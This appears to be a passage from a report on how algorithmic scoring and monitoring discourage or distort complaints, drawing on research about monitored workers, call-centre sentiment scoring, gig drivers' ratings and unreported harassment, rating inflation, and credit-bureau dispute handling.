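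Those workers may be wrong about their employers, but the belief alone can keep them quiet. The survey then examined health, safety and well-being, so it did not count the problems these workers kept to themselves.

Monitored workers sometimes take their complaints elsewhere. *More Than Monitoring* (Munn, 2024) summarises research by Ye and Zhao, who interviewed 12 Chinese workers and analysed more than 3,000 posts on the social network Weibo. Workers who could not strike or protest openly aired their discontent in forums and on social media. They also used technical tricks to look busy, and some aimed for a level of productivity that would get them neither promoted nor fired. China restricts protest far beyond the workplace, so monitoring can't be the only reason they didn't protest openly. But an employer who relied on a productivity dashboard would have seen busy workers and missed the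 grievances they posted publicly on Weibo.

### When monitoring provokes criticism

Monitoring can also make people more critical. In 2024 the psychologists Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek published four experiments that compared surveillance by an algorithm with surveillance by a person. In one set-up, participants on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while a research assistant or a supposed AI watched them and then told them they weren't producing enough. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of the people watched by the AI criticised the surveillance afterwards, compared with about 7% of those watched by a person. Those watched by the AI also came up with fewer ideas.

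Schlund and Zitek found more criticism of the algorithm in three of the four experiments, which is evidence against the idea that people fall silent because a machine is watching. It is better evidence than most chilling-effect research offers, because Schlund and Zitek assigned the observer at random in the theme park experiments and recorded what people said about it. But they compared two kinds of observer, so we can't tell from their result how much either group would have criticised the task with nobody watching.

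The participants criticised the AI to researchers who had no stake in defending it, and the AI had no power over their future income. In the inequality, both L (the loss from a lower score) and K (the effort of complaining) were close to zero. The experiments therefore measured how much people criticise when doing so takes little effort and carries little risk. A courier may feel just as irritated and still decide not to mention it because she could lose income. But anger makes some people speak up even when it harms them, and the experiments suggest that algorithms produce more of it. Nobody followed the participants into a job, so it is unclear which of these effects would be stronger there.

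In Schlund and Zitek's fourth experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre where either a person or an algorithm analysed their calls. Participants felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when they were told the algorithm was meant to help workers develop than when they were told it was meant to evaluate them. So some of the resentment seems to come from the evaluation itself, which is what a score adds to monitoring.

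Machine monitoring can also affect whether people tell the truth. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), participants privately saw a random number and reported it, and higher reports earned more money. A person or a machine might then check the report, and liars risked a penalty. Participants cheated by about the same amount under both when they knew how the checking worked, but they cheated more under the machine when the rules were unclear. Fewer exaggerated a little, and they tended instead to be honest or to claim the maximum.

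Reporting a die roll is very different from making a complaint, and participants in this experiment could gain by lying. But many scoring systems also keep their rules secret, and some depend on what people report about themselves. If the result holds outside the laboratory, secrecy could leave the overseer with more false reports as well as fewer honest ones.

### Call centres where software scores every call

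In British call centres, the score can affect pay. Pannini and Benassi surveyed more than 700 call centre workers in November 2025 (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026). In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of respondents had their voices constantly recorded. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of a conversation. Supervisors used to judge agents on a sample of their calls, but the software can analyse all of them.

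Recording every call makes it easier for managers to spot recurring problems. If hundreds of customers ring about the same billing error, the evidence is in the recordings whether or not any agent reports it. Monitoring can therefore replace some of the agents' complaints, at least about faults that customers mention on the phone. It won't pick up what agents say to one another about the scoring software.

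Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres. According to the representatives, sentiment measures can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%, which would be £100 a month for an agent with £250 in monthly variable pay. Some workers had seen their scores drop without explanation. Developers and managers usually assured them that the software analysed only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to accents and put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Many managers seemed to have a limited understanding of how the algorithms worked.

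If the software does react to tone, the agent could take more calls from angry customers and lose pay because of another department's billing error, much as the courier in Florence loses points because of a closed bridge.

Some call centres let agents ask a manager to review a call with a bad score, while in others agents find reviews hard to get. Workers appeared to feel less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them. That fits the inequality, because a manager who can reverse a mistake makes a low score less harmful to the agent and a complaint more likely to succeed. But the finding comes largely from union representatives, who hear many grievances and have an interest in pressing them. Employers who allow reviews may also treat their staff better in other ways. Workers who dislike the software less do not necessarily report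 more of its faults.

In *Contested Transparency*, Belloc, Burdin and colleagues found that, among more than 21,000 European establishments, those with employee representation used digital monitoring more. To test whether representation was the cause, they compared workplaces just above and just below the workforce sizes at which representation rules change. These workplaces should be similar in most other ways, so a difference in monitoring probably comes from representation. This comparison also showed that representation increased monitoring.

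Belloc and colleagues explain this by arguing that representatives secure safeguards, so workers react less badly to monitoring and it loses some of its power to discipline them. The American survey fits this account. 85% of unionised workers said their employer monitored them, compared with 64% of other workers, and unionised workers were also more likely to think the technology protected their health and safety (65% against 37%). So workers who are heavily monitored don't necessarily stay silent. A representative can pass on a worker's complaint without naming her, although neither set of figures measures how often this happens.

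Representation works less well if it comes late. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often decided to adopt the software before consulting representatives, who then had little chance of changing how it affected pay or discipline.

### Counting complaints before and after a score

Festic, Büchi and colleagues write that chilling-effect research still lacks a robust empirical test of its hypotheses, and that most of it has concerned political communication or digital advertising. The most useful test for scoring would be to count the complaints in a workplace before and after scoring is introduced, which few researchers have done.

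Even that count would be hard to interpret, because monitoring can change the number of harms as well as the number of reports. In Equitable Growth's survey, about 9% of workers whose employer monitored their productivity all the time had suffered an injury at work in the past year, compared with about 4% of those whose productivity nobody monitored electronically. Suppose each group has 100 workers, and two injured workers in each group report their injuries to management. A manager would see the same total for both groups, even though two of the nine injured workers (22%) reported in the monitored group and two of the four (50%) in the other.

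Researchers would also have to sort the complaints by subject, so that appeals about the new score don't hide a fall in reports of other faults.

When the total amount of harm is unknown, a company can still measure how often people report faults it already knows about. Say a server failure logs 400 couriers out of the app, and the company's records show which ones. If 120 of them report it, the report rate is 30%. If only 60 of 400 report a similar failure after the company introduces a score, the rate has halved, and a change in the amount of harm can't explain it. The failure shouldn't damage the couriers' scores, because that would give them a special reason to report it. The rate might also have fallen because couriers grew tired of reporting failures. A company that introduced its score one city at a time could check for this by comparing couriers who had a score with those who didn't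 yet.

Outside researchers can't easily run this test because the company holds both the failure logs and the support messages. They can survey workers about problems they kept to themselves, but the answers would have the same weakness as those in the Cambridge Analytica survey, and workers who fear their employer may not trust a questionnaire either.

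## Gig workers, customer ratings and unreported harm

Ride-hailing and delivery companies can tell from their own logs which couriers a server failure cut off, but they learn that a passenger threatened a driver only if somebody reports it. The worker who could report the threat also depends on ratings from customers, including the one who made it.

### From a bad rating to a lost account

Apps differ in the details, but a customer's rating typically reaches a worker's income in five steps:

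1. The customer gives the worker a number of stars.
2. The app averages the worker's ratings.
3. The company compares the average with a minimum, or with other workers' averages.
4. A worker with a low average gets fewer jobs or bonuses, or loses the account.
5. A worker who objects writes to a support system, which often replies automatically.

Suppose a driver's average over her last 100 ratings is 4.70, and the company may deactivate anyone below 4.60. (Both scores are invented.) Each one-star rating that replaces a five-star one lowers her average by 0.04, so three angry passengers could bring it down to 4.58. Her average would then recover slowly, because most of the older ratings being replaced are fives, so a new five usually changes nothing.

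In 2023, Uber and Lyft warned drivers on their websites that they could lose their accounts if their rating fell below a certain level, according to *Driving Danger* (2023), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of three American labour unions. The companies also told drivers that they could end or cancel a ride if they felt unsafe, but neither promised to ignore such rides when deciding whom to deactivate. Lyft warned that cancelling more than 15 rides could put an account at risk.

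Suppose a drunk, aggressive man is waiting for the driver outside a bar. She can cancel before he gets in, but that raises her cancellation rate. One driver in Colorado told the coalition that the app didn't list feeling unsafe as a reason for cancelling. She chose the closest reason, and the cancellation still counted against her. The company's data would show a cancellation with the wrong reason.

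If the driver lets the passenger in and tells him to behave, she can give him one star after the trip. She can also report him, but she may gain little from it. JC, a driver in Chicago, reported a passenger who had hit him over the head and thrown a brick at his car. Lyft told him it would not match him with that passenger again. Uber gave the Colorado driver the same answer after a passenger punched her and tried to choke her. This keeps B (the gain from complaining) small in the courier's inequality, because the driver avoids only one passenger among thousands, and that passenger can still ride with other drivers.

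A single accusation can also end an account, whatever the driver's average rating. Emilio, a driver in Illinois who is paralysed from the waist down, said Uber deactivated him after a passenger accused him of masturbating in the car. He learned the reason only by going to a company office, and he said nobody responded to his letters and calls. The coalition chose these stories, and they omit the companies' side. But a driver who hears them has good reason to raise her estimate of s, the chance that speaking up will harm her.

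### A survey of 906 drivers

The coalition surveyed 906 drivers in 35 states and Washington, DC, in February and March 2023. In the previous year, 67% had experienced some kind of violence, harassment or threat at work. Within this broad category, 52% of drivers reported verbal abuse, 40% damage to their vehicle, 26% a threat of physical harm, and 14% being grabbed, groped or hit.

About 60% of the drivers had given rides to passengers who made them feel unsafe. The survey asked these 536 drivers why, and they could give more than one reason. The most common, at 59%, was that the passenger might leave a bad review that could lead to deactivation. Almost as many feared losing income (57%) or a violent reaction from the passenger (57%), while 49% worried about their cancellation rate and 43% about their acceptance rate. Many of these drivers would therefore still have a reason to take such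 rides if the companies stopped using ratings.

Fear of reviews was more common among drivers of colour (70%) than among white drivers (54%). These figures exclude about a third of the 536 drivers, who apparently did not state their race.

The union coalition that surveyed the drivers campaigns on their behalf, so it has an interest in the results. It recruited people through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and drivers with a grievance are more likely to click on an advert about safety. In the survey, 40% of drivers said a company had deactivated them in the past year, which suggests either that the adverts drew more drivers with grievances or that deactivation is remarkably common. The coalition counts temporary suspensions as deactivations, and everyone surveyed had driven within the previous three months, so many of the deactivated drivers must have got their accounts back or worked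 through another app.

Some independent evidence supports the pattern, though not the exact figures. Reynolds (2026), in *Young women at risk*, analysed 2021 survey answers from American gig workers on a standing Pew Research Center panel. Black and Hispanic workers reported more harassment than white workers, as in the union survey. Women did not report more than men on average, but young women reported more than any other group.

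The survey measured whether drivers accepted rides, not whether they withheld complaints, which is its main weakness as evidence about unreported harm. A driver might accept a frightening passenger for fear of a bad review and then report him an hour later. To find the reporting rate, the coalition would have had to ask drivers who had experienced violence or threats whether they told the company.

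The coalition notes that drivers submitted 56% of the sexual assault complaints in Uber's safety report for 2019 and 2020. Fear of ratings therefore doesn't stop every driver from reporting the worst harms, but calculating a reporting rate would require knowing how many assaults went unreported.

Even a harm reported to the company may not become public. Uber's and Lyft's public safety reports covered fatal crashes, fatal physical assaults and sexual assaults. A city official who relied on them would not have learned about the blow to JC's head, even though JC had told Lyft about it.

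### Why workers stop reporting

Interviews can show what workers kept to themselves and why, which the survey could not. For *Brush it Off*, Ma, Rivera and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 women in the United States and Canada who drove passengers, delivered food or did household jobs through apps such as Uber, DoorDash and TaskRabbit. Many described playing along with harassment or joking about it until the customer left. An Uber driver whom the researchers call Annette had a passenger who refused to get out unless she kissed him. She promised to meet him after her shift, and he left.

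On another trip, Annette did object when a passenger kept touching her, and told him he would have to get out if he did it again. He gave her a low rating, which affected her standing with Uber and the promotions she could get, and she had almost no way to respond to it. Another driver, Jennifer, said standing up to a customer was often not worth it, because Uber would not ask for her side of the story after a bad rating.

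As the inequality predicts, the women who relied least on the apps found it easier to confront a customer or to stop working at risky hours. Ratings were only part of the reason women stayed silent. Jennifer also feared that a passenger might kill her if she spoke up. Jody, a courier, said she would not think of the app's panic button in danger because she would be thinking only of getting away.

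These women mostly held back from objecting to customers in person, rather than from reporting them to the company, which a driver can do from home. *Silenced by design* (Erbil and Özbilgin, 2026), based on interviews with 41 couriers, drivers and online freelancers in Turkey, includes a clearer case of a withheld report. Arda, a 22-year-old food courier, wanted to report a drunk and aggressive customer but decided against it because the customer might retaliate with a bad rating, or the company might settle the conflict by deactivating both of them.

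In the same study, a driver named Pars said a platform had once suspended him for two days for "suspicious activity" without explaining what he had done. He has a family to support, and since then he has not dared to question a fare or a rating. The platform may have had a sound reason for the suspension, but because it kept that reason secret, he came to see every later complaint as dangerous.

Workers in Turkey have more to fear from the state than workers in Dublin do, so it is hard to say how much of this fear comes from the apps. The Turkish government regularly suspends strikes, and fewer than 14% of workers belong to a union. So many people were reluctant to talk that Erbil and Özbilgin had to find participants through chains of trusted contacts.

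Yet couriers in Dublin and similar cities have stopped complaining too, often simply because it seems pointless. For *Tensions in algorithmic HRM* (human resource management), Duggan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 food couriers, 22 of them in Ireland and the rest in Britain and the Netherlands. One said he had complained all the time at first but no longer bothered, because it was just how the app worked. When the app froze during a delivery and made another courier late, the company cut his pay. He complained through the chat and got an automatic message.

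These couriers also took the blame for other people's delays. One waited 20 minutes for a busy restaurant to finish an order, and the customer then complained that the food was cold. The app immediately lowered his punctuality rating, although he had explained the delay to the customer. Couriers could report a long wait, but one said this only alerted the restaurant while she was still there. Couriers who have to collect food from the same restaurant again therefore have a good reason not to report it.

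Kougiannou and Mendonça (2021), in *Breaking the Managerial Silencing of Worker Voice in Platform Capitalism*, studied couriers in a British city in 2019, interviewing 29 of them and two company managers. The delivery companies at first had local offices and "courier leads", experienced riders who trained newcomers and could listen to concerns. They later replaced both with automated emails and then online forms. Couriers could still ring a call centre about an order in progress, but they had to report health and safety problems through the form.

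One courier used the form to ask for a new delivery bag because the lining had torn and it no longer kept food warm. The courier sent three reminders over four months, heard nothing, and gave up. Customers who received cold food during that time could have complained through the app in seconds, and the rating would have been recorded against the courier.

In these cases, q (the chance that complaining helps) had fallen close to zero. A promise that complaints will not affect ratings might have persuaded Arda to report his customer, but it would not persuade a courier who expects an automatic reply.

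Duggan and colleagues call the result "enforced silence" and suggest that companies deliberately design their systems to produce it. They interviewed only couriers, so their evidence for the silence is stronger than their evidence that companies intend it. The managers in the British study offer some evidence about intent. One said the company did not base its changes on consulting riders. The other conceded that experienced riders know shortcuts, but thought this mattered little because the algorithm suggests the fastest route anyway. The algorithm's route can be wrong, however, when a bridge has been closed.

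Other workers say nothing because they think the fault is their own. Nafiz, a 19-year-old grocery courier in Turkey, earned 20% less one week for the same hours. He first thought he must have done something wrong, because he assumed the algorithm was objective. Another courier, Zeki, needed two days to get used to an app update that had moved the buttons, and his deliveries took longer. Each courier sees only his own figures, so he can't tell whether everyone slowed down that week, though the company could if it checked.

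None of these studies can show how common such silence is. Ma and colleagues, for example, favoured experienced workers because they expected these workers to have faced more harassment. The interviews show that some workers withhold reports a company would need, and that they give different reasons for doing so.

### Customers who round up

Customers also withhold criticism. A customer whose curry arrives lukewarm may still give the soaked, apologetic courier five stars, because a lower rating could lose the courier work. *Boomerang* (2019), which presents a rating system for online piecework, reports that people who rate each other on such platforms often "generously round up" because they fear retaliation, give in to complaints or want to let someone keep working.

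On one online labour market, the average public rating rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 in nine years, according to *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018). Freelancers may have improved over that time. In *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), Filippas, Horton and Golden tried to separate real improvement from lower standards in an online marketplace, and attributed at least 35 to 45% of the rise in ratings to lower standards. If that share applies to a rise of 0.8 stars, lower standards account for about 0.3 of a star or more.

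They explain the drift with a model that rests on two assumptions. Giving bad feedback is costly to the rater, and future clients decide what counts as bad by comparing a rating with the usual one. The process then feeds itself:

1. Some raters who were mildly disappointed give five stars to avoid the cost of a lower rating.
2. The average rises, so four stars now looks like a warning.
3. Raters who would once have given four stars for decent work see that it would hurt the worker, and give five.
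4. The average rises again, and even three-star work starts to attract fives.

Filippas and colleagues tested the model using a change at the marketplace, which had introduced a new kind of feedback. Raters were candid while this feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when it suddenly became public. This is fairly strong evidence, because raters were using the same marketplace before and after, and what changed was who could see their answers. The private answers also predicted a freelancer's later feedback, both public and private, better than public ratings did.

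*Reputation Inflation* (2022) reports rising ratings in five online marketplaces. In a summary of the paper, the researchers attribute the pressure to give high ratings to raters' wish not to harm the person they rate. They add that ratings work because they can do harm, which is also why people stop giving honest ones.

The customer's choice follows an inequality similar to the courier's, except that the courier bears the loss. A customer who cares about the courier treats part of the courier's lost income as their own loss when deciding whether to tell the truth. Private feedback removes most of that deterrent, but probably only while customers believe it won't get anyone deactivated.

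When customers round up their ratings, they also make deactivation harsher. If nearly everyone gets five stars for ordinary work, a company that wants to single out bad workers has to set its minimum rating close to five. A passenger who thinks four stars means "good" then unintentionally pulls a driver with an average of 4.7 towards the cutoff. Customers keep mild complaints to themselves, so the company is left with the furious ones, which may have nothing to do with the worker. The form covers only the courier, so a customer whose curry arrives cold cannot report that the restaurant was late or that the app chose a bad route.

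Most of this evidence comes from freelance marketplaces, where a client may work with the same person for weeks. Ride-hailing passengers usually don't see a driver again, so they may feel less pressure to give a kind rating.

Platforms have tried to protect raters from retaliation. In 2007 eBay introduced one-sided feedback, in which buyers rated sellers anonymously and sellers saw only the totals. It later abolished negative ratings of buyers. Buyers then had less to fear, but sellers could no longer use ratings to warn one another about dishonest buyers. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* notes that rating inflation has largely persisted despite such measures.

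### What ratings are good for

Ratings help platform customers judge strangers. A passenger getting into a driver's car, or a client hiring a designer on another continent, has few other ways to do so. Filippas and colleagues criticize ratings, but they note that many studies have found them effective.

Ratings can be especially valuable to workers whom clients would otherwise distrust. Hasan and Hasan, who interviewed the Bangladeshi freelancers, cite earlier research on oDesk, which later became Upwork. Employers there were less likely to hire applicants from poorer countries, but a verified work history improved those applicants' chances more than it did other applicants'.

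Customers can suffer harm too, and ratings give them a way to report it. Tiffany, a driver in Ma and colleagues' study, said women passengers often felt uncomfortable with male drivers and were relieved to see her. If a driver harasses passengers, the company needs to hear about it quickly and act before it has proof beyond doubt. A rule that protected every driver from passengers' complaints would leave some dangerous drivers on the road.

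Better hiring does not necessarily make rides safer. To show that deactivating drivers over low ratings prevents harm, a researcher would have to compare assaults or crashes under different rules. Star ratings are also a crude way to find dangerous drivers. A passenger might give one star because the driver ran a red light, or because she told him to take his hand off her. The company can tell these cases apart only if it asks the passenger for a reason and the driver for her account.

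### Where workers talk instead

Workers who give up on the official channels still talk to one another. Baha, a driver in Turkey, told Erbil and Özbilgin that the drivers' "real app" was WhatsApp. His group warns members about police checks and about customers who cancel at the last minute and then leave a bad rating. Kemal, a food courier, belongs to a Telegram group whose blacklist includes a customer who regularly claims that his order never arrived to get a refund. The couriers share this information only with each other, though the platform would presumably like to have it.

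The couriers in the British city posted about roadworks and closures in a private Facebook group so that others could change their routes. If the courier in Florence had such a group, she could warn fifty colleagues about the bridge in a minute without risking her score. But the app would keep sending newcomers to the closed bridge, and the company would see only that some couriers had started to ignore its directions.

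Couriers also use group chats to swap tricks, some of which put false data into the system. One courier in Duggan and colleagues' study waited until he was well on his way to the customer before telling the app that he had left the restaurant. This made him look very fast and the restaurant look slow, and anyone who used his times to plan deliveries would expect too much of the next rider. In other groups, couriers agreed to refuse orders from restaurants that treated them badly, but the company's data would record the refusals without the reason for them.

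Couriers use these groups partly because managers aren't there, and they would probably move if managers joined to read the posts. The posts also leave out some workers' experiences. Several women told Ma and colleagues that they read workers' forums but rarely posted, because they found them hostile and dominated by men. When Penny, a driver, spoke up online about working conditions, another driver sent her a long threatening message. An overseer who read every post would still learn too little about the harassment of women.

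Strikes are much harder for a company to miss, but they take organisation and cost workers income. Under a booking score like Deliveroo's, strikers could also lose future shifts. In Turkey, couriers for the delivery company Trendyol won a 40% pay rise after protests in 2022, according to Erbil and Özbilgin, but some of those who took part lost their work or their access to the app.

The British couriers formed a network in February 2019 after one company cut its fees. In April the network sent a letter threatening a two-hour strike on a Saturday evening in May. Some of its demands concerned money, such as pay for time waiting at restaurants. Others described faults in the system. The app did not show couriers when an order would be ready, and the company could dismiss them without evidence or a hearing.

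The company had mostly ignored the network until then. Days before the strike, it agreed to pause courier sign-ups, offered a meeting and invited the network to test new features of the app. Fees had improved by June. A manager told Kougiannou and Mendonça that the company considers what riders raise through the app, surveys and protests, but weighs it against its business aims. Wrong maps and missing ready times cost the company money, so reports about them should easily fit those aims, yet the company invited the couriers to test the app only after they threatened to strike.

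After the summer, one of the companies began favoring mopeds and cars over bicycles when assigning orders, and the couriers went on strike every Saturday for three months.

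## Credit and tenant scores: disputes discouraged, ignored or never possible

In 1970, Congress gave Americans the right to dispute errors in their credit reports, and many use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that oversees lenders and credit reporting companies, received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). These complaints suggest that scoring does not always silence people, even though a bad credit score can keep someone from getting a mortgage or a flat.

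### How a dispute becomes a code

Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. They get their data from banks, card companies and debt collectors, which the industry calls furnishers. When someone applies for a loan, a formula turns the file into a score. FICO's usual score runs from 300 to 850. The rough weights FICO publishes are 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of accounts.

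None of these categories counts disputes, so filing one shouldn't in itself lower the score, but it can still make a loan harder to get. A disputed account may carry a flag, which the CFPB notes gives "essentially no detail" about the dispute. The Federal Housing Administration has required lenders to assess applications for mortgages it insures by hand if the applicant disputes delinquent debts of $1,000 or more. Someone in a hurry to buy a house may therefore have a reason to drop a valid dispute.

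The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025 over its handling of disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes how the process works:

1. The consumer disputes an entry by post, by phone or online, and can attach documents such as bank statements.
2. The credit bureau corrects a minority of entries itself. It sends the other disputes to the furnisher within five business days, usually through a web platform called e-OSCAR.
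3. The furnisher receives a one-page form. A three-digit code gives the reason for the dispute, sometimes with a short note and the consumer's documents.
4. The furnisher replies with a two-digit code, which tells the credit bureau to keep, change or delete the entry.
5. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to finish, and then five business days to tell the consumer the result.

Suppose a borrower owed $5,000 on a credit card and the bank agreed to settle for $3,000, but her credit report still shows an unpaid debt. According to the lawsuit, Experian offers no option for a settled account on its website and tells people in her position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sends the bank this dispute as code 106, which means only that she disputes the account's status or history. Experian's staff use a specific code for settlements, 010, when disputes arrive by phone or post.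 A bank clerk who sees code 106 could easily check the balance, find that she never paid the last $2,000, and confirm the entry.

The CFPB also alleges that Experian's staff sometimes fail to attach documents, and that the company accepts furnishers' answers even when they are improbable. In its case summary, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, the CFPB says some debts that Experian had deleted came back when a new company began reporting them, which would mean that a consumer who wins a dispute may have to fight it again. Experian denies the allegations and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly. The two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026.

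Codes help credit bureaus handle the volume of disputes, which at Experian alone typically exceeds a million a month. The system has also improved since 2012, when the CFPB found that furnishers received explanatory text with only 26% of disputes and that credit bureaus generally did not forward consumers' documents, according to a summary by the law professor Jeff Sovern. But staff have little time for each case. ProPublica (2026) reported that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million line items. That is about 222,000 items per worker, or one every 32 seconds of a 2,000-hour working year. Software presumably dealt with many of them, and TransUnion says it has since hired more people.

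The e-OSCAR form leaves out much of the detail that makes a complaint useful to an overseer. Even if a borrower isn't afraid to speak and explains her problem clearly, the bank may receive her complaint as a code shared with hundreds of other people's.

### More complaints, and less relief at two companies

The CFPB received about 352,400 complaints of all kinds in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, and credit reporting accounts for almost all of the increase. Monthly credit reporting complaints rose from roughly 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The number of people who complained is smaller, because one submission can name up to four companies and many people complain more than once.

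The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which replies and categorizes the outcome. In 2025 companies closed 40% of credit reporting complaints with "non-monetary relief", such as correcting the report, and 51% with only an explanation. Most of the rest got an administrative response, for example because the company suspected fraud.

These averages combine very different figures for the three credit bureaus. ProPublica analysed how often each company gave relief. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compared consumers' and companies' accounts of earlier disputes.

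| Credit bureau | Change in share of complaints with relief, 2024 to 2025 | Share of complainants whose earlier dispute the company confirmed, 2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | No similar fall | About 37% |
| Experian | From nearly 20% to under 1% | About 90% or more |
| TransUnion | Roughly halved by October 2025 | About 30% |

ProPublica links the falls in relief to cutbacks at the CFPB. Russell Vought, a White House official, became the agency's acting director in February 2025 and quickly ordered it to stop nearly all work. The agency froze investigations, tried to dismiss most of its staff, and dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion. Days before the change of administration, Equifax had agreed to pay $15 million and to reform its dispute process under a binding five-year order. It kept giving relief at about the same rate, while the other two companies gave less.

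That comparison suggests enforcement matters, but it covers only three companies, and each decides what to record as relief. TransUnion says it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to another internal channel. In a 2026 statement, the CFPB acknowledged that companies had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. It also said the three credit bureaus together closed 2.1 million complaints with such relief in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The number of reported corrections therefore rose even though two companies' rates fell.

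Older figures show that reported relief can be a poor measure of how companies handled complaints. The three companies reported relief for less than 2% of complaints in 2021, down from 25% in 2019, according to ABA Banking Journal (2022). In 2022 TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half. Equifax reported none, although the CFPB (2023) thought Equifax's letters to consumers suggested a rate similar to the others. Finding out how many errors remain would require checking the credit reports themselves.

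The CFPB has also made complaining harder. On 4 February 2026 it added notices telling people to dispute errors with the credit bureau before they complain to the agency. The notices appear for every type of complaint, including those about mortgages and debt collection, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the changes, reports in *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) that the credit bureaus' trade association had asked for such a notice on 27 January. The trade association says that misuse of the system takes resources away from legitimate complaints.

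The notice asks people to dispute with the company first, and about 90% of complainants say they did. Equifax and TransUnion confirm far fewer of these disputes, as the table shows. The CFPB is considering a new way for credit bureaus to return complaints from people who have not disputed first. If it relies on the companies' records, someone who did dispute first could have their complaint returned because the company has no record of the dispute.

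In June 2026 the CFPB announced further changes, including requiring people who create an online account to verify a mobile number as well as an email address. This should stop some bots but also excludes people without a mobile phone. The agency is exploring how to deal with users who abuse the system, and NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the agency has not defined abuse. For a consumer deciding whether to complain, an undefined penalty raises s, the chance that complaining does harm.

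In August the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their problems because they are one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The accounts are one-sided, since nobody checks them before publication, but publishing them lets journalists and researchers find faults that the complaint form's categories don't cover. The agency can still read them if it has the staff. One proposal would cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size in early 2025, according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026).

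Despite all this, people in at least one region were still complaining in the autumn of 2026. In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, complaints of all kinds rose by 29% in a year while the number of people getting relief fell by 17%, according to News 12's *Complaints rise, relief falls as CFPB cuts hit tri-state consumers* (2026). People may not have known that their chances of getting relief were falling. Complaining had also become much easier, which helps explain the increase and creates a different problem for the overseer.

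### Real disputes among mass-produced ones

Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries on their credit reports, including entries that are correct. Social media influencers encourage followers to file disputes, and AI tools can write and submit them in bulk. The CFPB says the resulting volume makes it harder to deal with genuine complaints and to use complaint data to spot risks.

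Nobody knows how many complaints are fake. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved, together about 9% of the complaints the agency forwarded. A single credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, so their number depends heavily on how that company identifies fraud. Experian, however, has told the CFPB that the vast majority of recent complaints are illegitimate.

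A flood of form letters can harm people with real errors in their credit reports. Suppose a credit bureau can carefully check 1,000 disputes a day, and it receives 500 genuine ones and 500 form letters. It can check them all. If software then raises the number of form letters to 9,500 and staff pick disputes at random, they check one in ten, including only about 50 of the 500 genuine ones.

The company adds a filter that looks for signs of a credit repair firm, such as familiar wording. The filter rejects 95% of the form letters but also, mistakenly, 20% of the genuine disputes. Staff can check all of the remaining 475 form letters and 400 genuine disputes. This works much better than picking at random, but the company now refuses 100 people a day with real errors. It may never find out, because it doesn't investigate the disputes it filters out.

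Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, seems to be one of those people. A $240,000 student loan belonging to her ex-husband appeared on her report, and her score fell by about 85 points. She disputed the debt twice with the credit bureaus and then complained to the CFPB, and all three companies replied that they had verified the debt. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming she did not owe the money. TransUnion sent back a postcard saying it believed the request had not come from her. She sued all three companies in January 2026.

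The CFPB and a House subcommittee both found that the credit bureaus' methods for detecting third parties were too broad and led the bureaus to dismiss legitimate concerns. A dispute written from a template can also be true, since many people with a real error look for a sample letter online.

Ignored disputes raise the total number of disputes because people file them again. Sheppard contacted TransUnion four times about one debt, and would have done so only once if the first dispute had worked. An overseer who sees the total rise can't tell whether errors have become more common, software has made it easier to complain, or people are repeating complaints about problems that nobody fixed.

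The credit bureaus also mass-produce their answers. The CFPB found that a company had sent replies with almost the same wording more than 1,000 times. By mid-2025, all three companies took more than 50 days on average to respond.

### Does the law keep people disputing?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits lenders' ability to treat frequent disputes as a warning sign. Creditors may not discriminate against an applicant who "has in good faith exercised any right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act" (*Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)*, Federal Register, 2011). Those rights include disputing errors in a credit report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also bans discrimination by race, sex and religion.

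A bank is not allowed to reject an applicant because she filed three disputes in good faith, even if people who have filed three or more default slightly more often than others. Fiverr, by contrast, can lower a freelancer's score for disputes that were the client's fault.

The rule doesn't protect someone who disputes a debt they know they owe. It binds creditors, so it doesn't cover an employer who reads the same credit report. It also covers complaints to the CFPB less clearly than disputes with a credit bureau, because those complaints rest mainly on a 2010 law outside the Consumer Credit Protection Act. A rejected applicant who suspects her disputes counted against her would find it hard to prove, because she can't see the lender's model.

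This protection dates from the 1970s, so it can't explain why complaints have multiplied since 2019, but it may help explain why disputing was already common. If so, it is probably because the rule restrains lenders. When lenders don't penalize disputes, borrowers don't hear of penalties that might deter them, even if they have never heard of the rule.

People may also dispute errors for other reasons that fit the inequality. Correcting a large error can be worth thousands of dollars (a high B), and software has made disputes easier to write (a low K). Many people who dispute already have a damaged score and can't lose much more (a low L). No evidence separates these explanations from the effect of the law. A researcher would need to compare similar borrowers with and without the legal protection, but it applies throughout the United States.

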